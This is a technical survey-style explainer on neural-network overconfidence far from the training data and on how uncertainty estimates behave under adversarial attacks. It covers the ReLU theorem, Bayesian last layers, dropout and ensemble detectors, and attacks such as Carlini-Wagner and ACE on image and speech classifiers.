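An adversarial example stays close to a real image and only has to cross a nearby decision boundary, whereas a fooling image isn't made from a real image and can be any distance from one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fooling images lie deep inside the region the network assigns to a class, far from the boundary and from the training data. A classifier has to put every possible input in some class, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a class's region can be far larger than the part that training images occupy.

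The patterned images often contain features of the class the network assigns them. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of these features are repeated, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They also retrained the networks with fooling images as a separate class. On ImageNet, this cut the median confidence in new patterned images from 88% to 12%, but on MNIST, new fooling images still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining.

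### The ReLU theorem

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a large family of networks, multiplying all the values of almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as you like. Finding high-confidence inputs for these networks therefore doesn't require the kind of search that Nguyen and colleagues used to find their images.

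The family is ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The ReLU is the function $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The theorem also applies to networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on, because the number it receives is positive, or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its logits are an affine function of the input:

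$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ has one row per class. A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions have flat sides and are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it.

As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards from the origin along a ray through the input $x$. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray can't leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

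In that last region, let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ for class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its logit leads that of any other class $j$ by

$$g_j(\alpha) = \alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_j)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays the same, so every lead grows without limit. The confidence is

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} e^{-g_j(\alpha)}}$$

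and it tends to 1 because every exponential tends to 0.

This only works if a single class has the fastest-growing score. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. Ties are then possible only in a vanishingly small share of directions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input. They consider this condition very weak. It fails where all the ReLUs in the last hidden layer are off, since the output is then constant, but this excludes only rays that eventually stay in such a region.

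For example, a network with a single input $x$, trained on values between −1 and 1, might have logits $x$ and $-x/2$. The gap between them is $1.5x$. At $x = 1$, the edge of the training data, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. At $x = 2$ the gap is 3 and the confidence is 95.3%. At $x = 10$ the gap is 15 and the confidence is 99.99997%, far higher than on any input the network was trained on.

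Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that are centered on the training inputs and decay with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$ far from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a classifier built from ReLU networks whose confidence also provably falls far from the data.

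Ensembles don't reliably solve the problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that scaling up a single input feature is enough to drive one network's confidence to 1, under somewhat stricter conditions on $V$. They also proved that the predictive entropy and mutual information of an ensemble, or of Monte Carlo dropout, settle at fixed values as the feature grows. This uncertainty can remain high. If three of five networks become certain of "cat" and two of "dog", the average stays at 60/40 however far the input moves. But if all five become certain of the same class, both measures of uncertainty end up near zero.

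### Why temperature scaling doesn't help

In the example, dividing the logits by a temperature of $T = 3$ cuts the gap at $x = 10$ from 15 to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. At $x = 30$ the gap is 15 again, because dividing by $T$ only means that an input must be $T$ times as far out to get the same confidence. A much larger $T$ would increase that distance, but it would also flatten the predictions people care about. Even $T = 3$ lowers the confidence at $x = 1$ from 82% to 62%.

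Distant inputs don't affect the choice of $T$, because the held-out data resemble the training data. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the fitted value is typically above 1 for an overconfident network. The underconfident newer models that Hekler and colleagues studied need a $T$ below 1 to correct their confidence, which makes the gaps grow faster.

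With two classes, temperature scaling can't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. A detector that thresholds confidence therefore has the same AUROC with or without scaling, apart from rounding.

### What the theorem leaves open

Pixel values are bounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, all images lie inside a box, and a ray may leave the box long before it reaches its last region. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They then clipped the results to valid pixel values. For ordinarily trained networks, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence, while training that lowers confidence around noise made such images rarer. Scaling up noise can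 therefore produce high confidence on valid images, even though the proof doesn't cover them. These images are extreme, though, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it leaves about 88% of the values at the maximum.

Many newer networks also fall outside the theorem because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, a single normalisation layer keeps the expected output bounded however far away the input is. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In their small experiments with finite networks, the outputs also levelled off. This doesn't guarantee low confidence in a classifier, because bounded outputs can still have a large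 gap between them. With two classes, a gap of 7 gives 99.9% confidence.

The theorem also doesn't specify the distance at which confidence becomes high, so it can't be used to predict confidence on inputs near the data. A photograph of a house number is no brighter than one of a truck, and a perturbation of 8/255 barely changes an image. Confidence does fall on many such moderately unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as blur, sketches and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a CIFAR-10 classifier is 10% for each class.

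Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the network's internal features. Unfamiliar images match the learned weights less well, so the features shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. Multiplying an input by a large number has the opposite effect because it makes the features larger.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. FGSM examples on MNIST produced larger features than clean images throughout the network, and the predictions moved away from the cautious guess. They suggest that the attack aligns the features more closely with the weights. Speckled noise on photographs of faces made another network predict higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. On this evidence, confidence depends on how strongly an input triggers the features the network has learned. Unfamiliar inputs often trigger them weakly, but attacks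 and some textures can trigger them strongly.

### A Bayesian last layer

The theorem applies to a network with one fixed set of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that, with two classes, treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to keep the confidence away from 1.

Leave the earlier layers alone and let $\phi(x)$ be the features they compute. Then replace the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Kristiadi and colleagues mostly used the Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit to the data. This requires no retraining. Averaging the predictions over the Gaussian gives a confidence of approximately $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$, where

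$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary margin, and $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ is the variance of that margin. Far out along a ray, doubling the input roughly doubles the features. This doubles the margin but also its standard deviation, so the ratio levels off. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction, $|z|$ tends to a limit no greater than

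$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}$$

In the earlier example, suppose that the weight of 1.5 has a standard deviation of 1. The confidence is then 87% at $x = 2$ and 91% at $x = 10$, and it never exceeds 92%. Far from the data, every plausible weight gives a nearly certain prediction, but about 7% of the weights are negative and predict the other class, so the exact limit is 93%, slightly above the formula's 92%. The predicted class stays the same everywhere, because $z$ is zero exactly where the ordinary margin is zero.

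Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on pairs of easily confused classes, using random noise multiplied by 100 as the OOD inputs. The table gives the average confidence on the noise and, in brackets, the AUROC for telling the noise from familiar images.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% (0.002) | 100% (0.451) | 67.5% (0.996) |
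| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% (0.113) | 97.6% (0.113) | 50.6% (0.995) |
| SVHN | 98.8% (0.505) | 95.9% (0.505) | 51.2% (0.998) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% (0.015) | 100% (0.000) | 53.5% (0.936) |

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. A wider Gaussian lowers confidence everywhere, including near the data. In the example, a standard deviation of 5 lowers confidence far from the data to 62%, but it also lowers confidence at $x = 1$ to 61%. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width using familiar images and random noise, so the test inputs were scaled-up versions of the kind used for tuning. Average confidence on the familiar CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

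The guarantee also still allows high confidence, because a limit below 1 can be very close to 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in the follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute this to the standard deviation growing only as fast as the margin. They add infinitely many ReLU features that have almost no effect near the data. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation outgrows the margin and the confidence falls to $1/K$.

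The original proof covers only two classes. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to more classes, using a further approximation. The paper with the original proof also reported ten-class experiments on noise multiplied by 2,000. The Bayesian last layer cut a CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left an MNIST network's confidence at 99.9%, with an AUROC of 0.096. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain lowered the MNIST confidence to 55.6%, but predictions took about 24 times as long.

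A Bayesian last layer helps only modestly on ordinary OOD photographs. When Eschenhagen and colleagues gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN, the Bayesian last layer lowered its average confidence from 77.5% to 60.5%. The AUROC for detecting the SVHN photographs rose only from 0.917 to 0.936, while an ordinary ensemble reached 0.954. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the Bayesian last layer raised the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.908.

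Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the method ignores uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers give a strange input the same features as a familiar one, the last layer gives both the same prediction and uncertainty. So an attack that gives a photograph of a dog the features of a typical cat also gives it the low uncertainty of a typical cat.

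## Does uncertainty rise on adversarial inputs?

Even when an attacker tries to change only the label and not the uncertainty estimate, uncertainty rises under some attacks and falls under others. The result depends largely on how far the attack pushes the image past the decision boundary, and on whether the estimate measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are or how much several networks disagree.

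### Splitting uncertainty in two

Suppose $T$ networks, from an ensemble or from repeated runs with dropout, give an input the probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_T$, with average $\bar p$. The predictive entropy then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I$$

The sum on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how unsure the individual networks are on average. The remainder $I$ measures how much they disagree. It is called mutual information because it equals how much we would expect to learn about which network is right from seeing the input's true label.

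The table shows three cases with two networks and two classes. Entropy is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) twice | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) twice | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

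When both networks give 99% to the same class, every measure is low. If that class is wrong, none of these numbers reveals it.

Smith and Gal used MNIST to show how predictive entropy and mutual information differ. They took 3,000 pairs of digits from different classes and blended each pair in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits, which look like nothing in the training set. Averaging the pair's codes from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) gives something more like a single ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information was clearly higher for the overlaid digits.

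Researchers usually treat expected entropy as the aleatoric part of uncertainty and mutual information as the epistemic part, but this is only an approximation. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that expected entropy depends heavily on which networks are included in the average, and can be higher or lower than the true ambiguity of the data.

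### Why a confident average rules out disagreement

Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. Each term $-p \log p$ in an entropy is at least zero when $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so the expected entropy is at least zero too. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this quantity, and therefore

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) \;\le\; H(\bar p)$$

Attacks that change the predicted label tend to raise confidence as a side effect. PGD keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the label has flipped, and a targeted attack keeps raising the target's probability. Since probabilities add up to one, the prediction ends up concentrated on a wrong class. When the averaged prediction gives 99% to one of two classes, predictive entropy is 0.08 bits, and mutual information can't exceed that.

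Below this ceiling, the two measures can still move in opposite directions. Suppose two networks both give a photograph of a dog 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat". Predictive entropy is 0.97 bits and mutual information is zero. After an attack, one network gives 99% for "cat" and the other 75%. The average is now 87% for "cat", so predictive entropy has fallen to 0.56 bits, but mutual information has risen to 0.11 bits. A detector that flags high predictive entropy would therefore be less likely to flag the attacked image than the original, while one that flags high mutual information would be more likely to.

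### A Bayesian model with no adversarial examples

If the networks covered every plausible explanation of the training data, one might expect them to disagree wherever the data do not settle the answer. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a proof. (They are the same two researchers as Smith and Gal, in the other order.)

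They count only confident mistakes. By their definition, an adversarial example is either an input far from the training data that the model classifies confidently, or a perturbed copy of a confidently classified input that the model confidently assigns to another class. With two classes and 90% as the threshold for "confidently", the argument has five premises:

1. No training input has both labels.
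2. The model ignores every change that leaves the label the same, such as shifting a digit sideways. Each training image then stands for all its variants, and together the variants cover all valid inputs.
3. Every network in the average gives the correct label of every training image, variants included, a probability of 1.
4. The averaged prediction changes continuously with the input.
5. Mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 prediction, everywhere except in small balls around the training images and their variants.

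Premises 3 and 4 imply that each training image has a ball around it in which the model assigns the image's label a probability above 90%, so no perturbation inside the ball changes the predicted class. Outside all the balls, mutual information is above 0.47 bits. Predictive entropy is at least as high, which puts the confidence of a two-class prediction below 90%. The model therefore classifies every input either correctly or with less than 90% confidence, and neither case counts as an adversarial example.

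The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which assumes that the model becomes unsure before its prediction can flip. This assumption is close to the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that not every Bayesian network could satisfy the premise, and that they did not prove that a model satisfying it exists.

Premise 5, taken literally, is also slightly too strong for a continuous model. At the edge of a ball the average is still 90% confident, so mutual information there can't exceed 0.47 bits. Requiring only 0.29 bits outside the balls fixes this and still ensures that no input there gets more than 95% confidence.

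Real networks satisfy some of these premises better than others:

- **Ambiguity.** Real datasets contain ambiguous images, but Gal and Smith say that the proof can be adapted to allow for them.
- **Invariance.** Convolutional networks ignore some harmless changes, such as small shifts, but nobody can list all the changes that leave the label of a photograph the same. Gal and Smith illustrate the premise with a dataset of two concentric spheres, one per class. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still had adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, whereas a network that ignored rotation would need only one training point per sphere. A model that misses some of these changes may reject valid inputs as unfamiliar.
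- **Perfect fit.** A softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly 1, though it can come very close.
- **Continuity.** The usual networks satisfy this.
- **Fast-rising uncertainty.** This is where practical methods fall short. The Bayesian last layer, for example, can't become less certain about an attacked image whose features match those of a familiar one.

### A near-ideal test

To test the theory, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples many plausible sets of weights. It is the reference method for Bayesian networks but too slow for large ones. They built a dataset from an autoencoder trained on MNIST, using only the digits 0, 1 and 4, so they knew the true probability density of every image. HMC's mutual information was high where the density was low. When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell as they became adversarial, as the manifold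 hypothesis predicts.

They then attacked both kinds of network with the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that won a 2017 competition. For the HMC network, the attack drew a new set of weights at every step so that it targeted the whole collection. The table compares the attack with random noise of the same size.

| Network and budget | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
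|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

With the larger budget, the ordinary network was wrong almost every time and more confident than it was on noisy images. The HMC network resisted the attack much better and became less certain as the perturbation grew, which supports the theory. However, it was also much more sensitive to noise than the ordinary network, and its entropy was almost as high after noise as after the attack. High entropy could therefore be used to detect that an image had been disturbed, but hardly to tell whether the disturbance was adversarial.

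### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a substitute for HMC that takes less computation, and the same researchers examined where its uncertainty estimates fail. They compressed each MNIST image to two numbers, decoded a grid of points from the resulting plane back into images, and measured a network's uncertainty about each image as mutual information. Near the training data, the dropout network's uncertainty looked reasonable. Further away, they found "holes" where the network was confident about images that did not resemble digits. In some of these holes, dropout gave a mutual information of zero where HMC gave a clearly positive value.

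Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout's tendency to stay close to one solution. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and they form separate clusters. Dropout training minimises a quantity that penalises covering implausible weights far more than missing plausible ones, so dropout tends to cover only one cluster.

An ensemble of dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, partly filled the holes. Smith and Gal caution that the ensemble's average matches the true Bayesian average only if the clusters are about equally plausible and training reaches them about equally often.

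The holes also allow an attack that needs no gradients. Gal and Smith searched the grid for points far from any training image where the network was still confident, and turned them into meaningless images that it classified as digits. These are fooling images rather than small perturbations of real digits. Smith and Gal suggest that ordinary attacks exploit the same holes, but the maps don't show this, because a two-dimensional plane contains hardly any of the directions an attacker can perturb an image in.

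### The first dropout detector

A year before these maps, dropout had looked like a promising way to catch attacks. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout switched on and computed how much the outputs $\hat y_t$ varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^\top \hat y_t - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Bigr)^{\!\top}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Bigr)$$

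This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. Smith and Gal showed that it is the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two usually behave alike. For the two contradictory networks in the earlier table, the summed variance is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

Feinman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the variance and the feature-density score that later failed on CIFAR-10. They reported AUROCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN for telling attacked images from clean and noisy ones, with the same attacks used in training and testing. Carlini and Wagner later found that the variance alone caught 75% of their attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack ignored the detector, but that the attack succeeded 98% of the time when it took the detector into account.

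But even in the original results, the variance did not always rise. Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two ways, stopping as soon as the label changed or continuing for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point. On CIFAR-10, the variance rose for 83% of images when the attack stopped early, but for only 4% when it continued. On MNIST, it rose for 99% and 61%, respectively. The combined detector still reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the longer CIFAR-10 attack because the density score fell for 99% of those images.

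The variance fell because a confident averaged prediction limits it, just as it limits mutual information. If the averaged prediction gives 99% to one of two classes, the variances can't add up to more than 0.02. The longer attack had pushed the images deep into the wrong class, where the thinned-out networks agreed with one another.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal compared entropy and mutual information on a more realistic task, telling photographs of cats from those of dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and ran each image through it 20 times. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives the AUROCs for a budget of 5 out of 255. FGM is a single-step attack like FGSM.

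| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Labels changed, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| MIM | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| FGM | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |

Under BIM and MIM with dropout on, attacked photographs usually had lower entropy than unattacked ones. Smith and Gal attribute this to the many photographs that were ambiguous to the network and so had high entropy before the attack. The attacks replaced uncertain predictions with confident wrong ones.

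Mutual information was the only measure that tended to be higher on adversarial inputs, but its AUROC of 0.73 is far too low for a security system. Under FGM its AUROC was close to chance, and it fell to 0.50 when Smith and Gal counted only the FGM images that had fooled the network. One reason for these weak results may be that they applied dropout only to the new part of the network. The rest produced identical features in all 20 runs, so the runs could differ only in how the new part processed those features.

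If the entropy detector flagged unusually low entropy instead of high entropy, its AUROC would rise from 0.07 to 0.93. This is higher than the AUROC for mutual information, but using this rule requires knowing beforehand that attacks will make the network too confident. The rule would fail against an attack that stops just past the decision boundary.

### Ensembles, speech and CLIP

Later experiments do not support a general preference for mutual information. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked one network in each ensemble with a budget of 8/255. They kept only images that the attacked network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

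Under FGSM, entropy rose, and the entropy of the averaged prediction was among the best detectors, while measures of disagreement did worse. Under PGD, measures of disagreement worked best. The attacked network's own entropy fell below its value on clean images, and the entropy of the averaged prediction rose only slightly.

In speech recognition, entropy was the more dependable measure. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) used PGD to make a spoken-digit recogniser output a sequence the attacker chose. They tested an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks, a dropout network and a Bayesian network that learns a distribution over its weights. The table gives the AUROCs for separating 1,000 attacked recordings from 1,000 clean ones.

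| Network | Entropy, budget 0.02 | Mutual information, budget 0.02 | Entropy, budget 0.05 | Mutual information, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.997 | – | 0.989 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Dropout | 0.991 | 0.411 | 0.978 | 0.498 |
| Bayesian | 0.998 | 0.462 | 0.988 | 0.794 |

The ordinary network did as well as the three designed to measure uncertainty. The recogniser was small, with two hidden layers of 100 units and a vocabulary of ten digits. Däubener and colleagues suggest testing whether the networks would differ more with a large vocabulary.

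*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks usually lowered the predictive entropy of CLIP, a widely used model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP was therefore typically more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. The paper tested PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, on 16 datasets, and all three lowered entropy on most of them. A perturbation budget of only 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy from 64% to less than 6%. Lu and colleagues reduced the drop in entropy by retraining the image part of CLIP so that its outputs on attacked images resembled those on clean ones.

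### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where an attack stops. If a two-class network gives a clean image a margin of 4, its confidence is 98% and its entropy is 0.13 bits. As an attack lowers the margin, entropy rises to 1 bit at the decision boundary, where the margin is 0, and then falls again. The label is wrong at margins of −2, −4 and −8, but compared with the clean image, entropy is higher at −2 (0.53 bits), the same at −4 (0.13 bits) and lower at −8 (0.004 bits).

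This explains the difference between the short and long versions of BIM in Feinman and colleagues' experiment. It also fits the ordinary network that Gal and Smith attacked, whose entropy was 0.45 with a budget of 0.1 but only 0.03 with a budget of 0.2. FGSM takes one step and often ends near the boundary, while PGD keeps going. That would explain why Schweighofer and colleagues saw entropy rise under FGSM and the attacked network's entropy fall under PGD.

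Whether an attack raises or lowers entropy also depends on how uncertain the network was about the clean image. A clean image with a margin of 1 has 73% confidence and 0.84 bits of entropy, so an attack only has to push the margin past −1 to lower the entropy. Many of the cat and dog photographs started with similar uncertainty, and the noisy images in the comparison group probably raised that group's entropy further. CLIP is also uncertain about many clean images, because it chooses among classes it was never specifically trained to separate. Schweighofer and colleagues, by contrast, started from images that the network had classified correctly, which tend to have low entropy and so more room for it to rise.

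Unlike an image, a speech recording involves many predictions. Däubener and colleagues computed the entropy at every time step and used the highest value, so a single uncertain step could reveal the attack. If an attack gave each time step an independent 2% chance of being uncertain, a recording with 100 steps would have an 87% chance of containing at least one uncertain step. Taking the highest value can't be the whole explanation, because they appear to have summarised mutual information the same way, and for the dropout network it did no better than guessing.

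Results also depend on whether one measures variation before or after the softmax. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) reported that the dropout variance for an image of a grenade rose from 0.22 to 5.61 under PGD. With four classes, the variances of the probabilities can't add up to more than 0.75, so the figure must refer to something else, perhaps the logits. Logits have no upper limit and can vary widely while the probabilities barely change. For example, two dropout runs with logit margins of 10 and 20 both give nearly 100% to the same class. The result comes from a single image, and Lekhak and colleagues warn that other attacks may not produce the same trend.

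Finally, the experiments attacked different models. Schweighofer and colleagues fooled one network in an ensemble of ten, so the other nine could still predict other classes. Smith and Gal attacked the dropout network itself, whose runs share most of their weights, and the averaged entropy collapsed. Schweighofer and colleagues expect that attacking a whole ensemble would give similar results to their own, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. But transfer also means that the other networks make the same mistake. An attack on the average would push them all towards the same wrong class, and the more confident the average prediction becomes, the less the networks can disagree.

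## What happens when the attack targets the uncertainty estimate?

An attack that aims only to change the predicted label often makes the network more confident. An attacker can also target the confidence directly, because most uncertainty estimates, like the training loss, have a gradient with respect to the pixels.

Take Gal and Ghahramani's post office, where a network sorts letters by zip code and a person reads the ones it is uncertain about. Let $f(x)$ be the network's label, $y$ the correct one and $U(x)$ the uncertainty estimate. The altered input $x'$ has to stay within the perturbation budget. The attacker may then have any of four aims:

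| Aim | Attacker's problem | Effect at the post office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confident | Minimise $U(x')$ with $f(x') \neq y$ | The letter skips the person and goes to the wrong town |
| Right but unsure | Maximise $U(x')$ with $f(x') = y$ | A person has to read a letter that the network had read correctly |
| Wrong confidence, same label | Keep $f(x') = f(x)$, but raise $U$ where the network is right and lower it where it is wrong | Misread letters skip the person, who checks correct readings instead |
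| Unfamiliar input made confident | Minimise $U(x')$ for an OOD input | The network sorts a letter that has no zip code on it |

A few letters of the second kind do little harm, but thousands would overwhelm the staff. The third aim is the hardest to notice. Suppose the network misreads 50 of 1,000 letters and a person checks the 100 least certain readings. These normally include 40 of the mistakes, so only ten letters go astray. If an attacker reverses the order of confidence, all 50 go astray, but the network's accuracy is still 95%.

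In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) argue that if someone tampers with an input in a way that means nothing to a person, the network should give the same answer as before and still tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In their view, it should not become unsure because of such a change.

### Fooling every dropout network at once

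Carlini and Wagner pursued the first aim against the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, which flags an image if the network's predictions for it vary too much between runs. They began by adding the detector to their attack as an extra class, whose logit exceeds all others when the variance is above the threshold. This mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The variance depends on softmax probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude, so no constant $c$ balanced the parts of the objective.

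Their second attack leaves the variance out of the objective. It fixes $K$ random choices of which units to drop, which gives $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and then looks for one image that fools them all:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

Here $\ell_{Z_j}$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss for network $j$. If enough sampled networks assign the input to the target class, a new random run will very probably do so too, and the variance will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

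The attack did need larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average $L_2$ distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, a distortion of 1.1 changes each value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the extra distortion to the attacker not knowing which units the detector will drop. The attacker has to fool networks not seen in advance, much as when an attacker has no access to the real network and relies on transferability. On CIFAR-10, examples that transfer between networks need about four times the usual distortion. An attacker who already uses that much needs little more to succeed without the real network. On MNIST, examples made for one dropout network fooled another, trained on different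 data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences and considered this defence the only one they had not completely broken. They called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

### Spoiling confidence without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, pursued the third aim. Their attack, ACE, takes a single step along the gradient of the confidence score $\kappa$:

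$$x' = x \mp \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \kappa(x)\bigr)$$

If the network classifies $x$ correctly, the sign is minus, which lowers the network's confidence. Otherwise the sign is plus. If the step changes the label, the attacker halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and the changes can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because no image has to cross a decision boundary.

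To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv sort the predictions by confidence, compute the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and average these error rates. The result is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. If the order is random, the AURC equals the network's overall error rate $e$. In the worst case every mistake comes before every correct prediction. The error rate is then 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and $e/c$ at any larger coverage $c$, which gives

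$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

The table compares these two values with the results on ImageNet for an attacker who had the network.

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50s | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
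| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout runs | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.640 |

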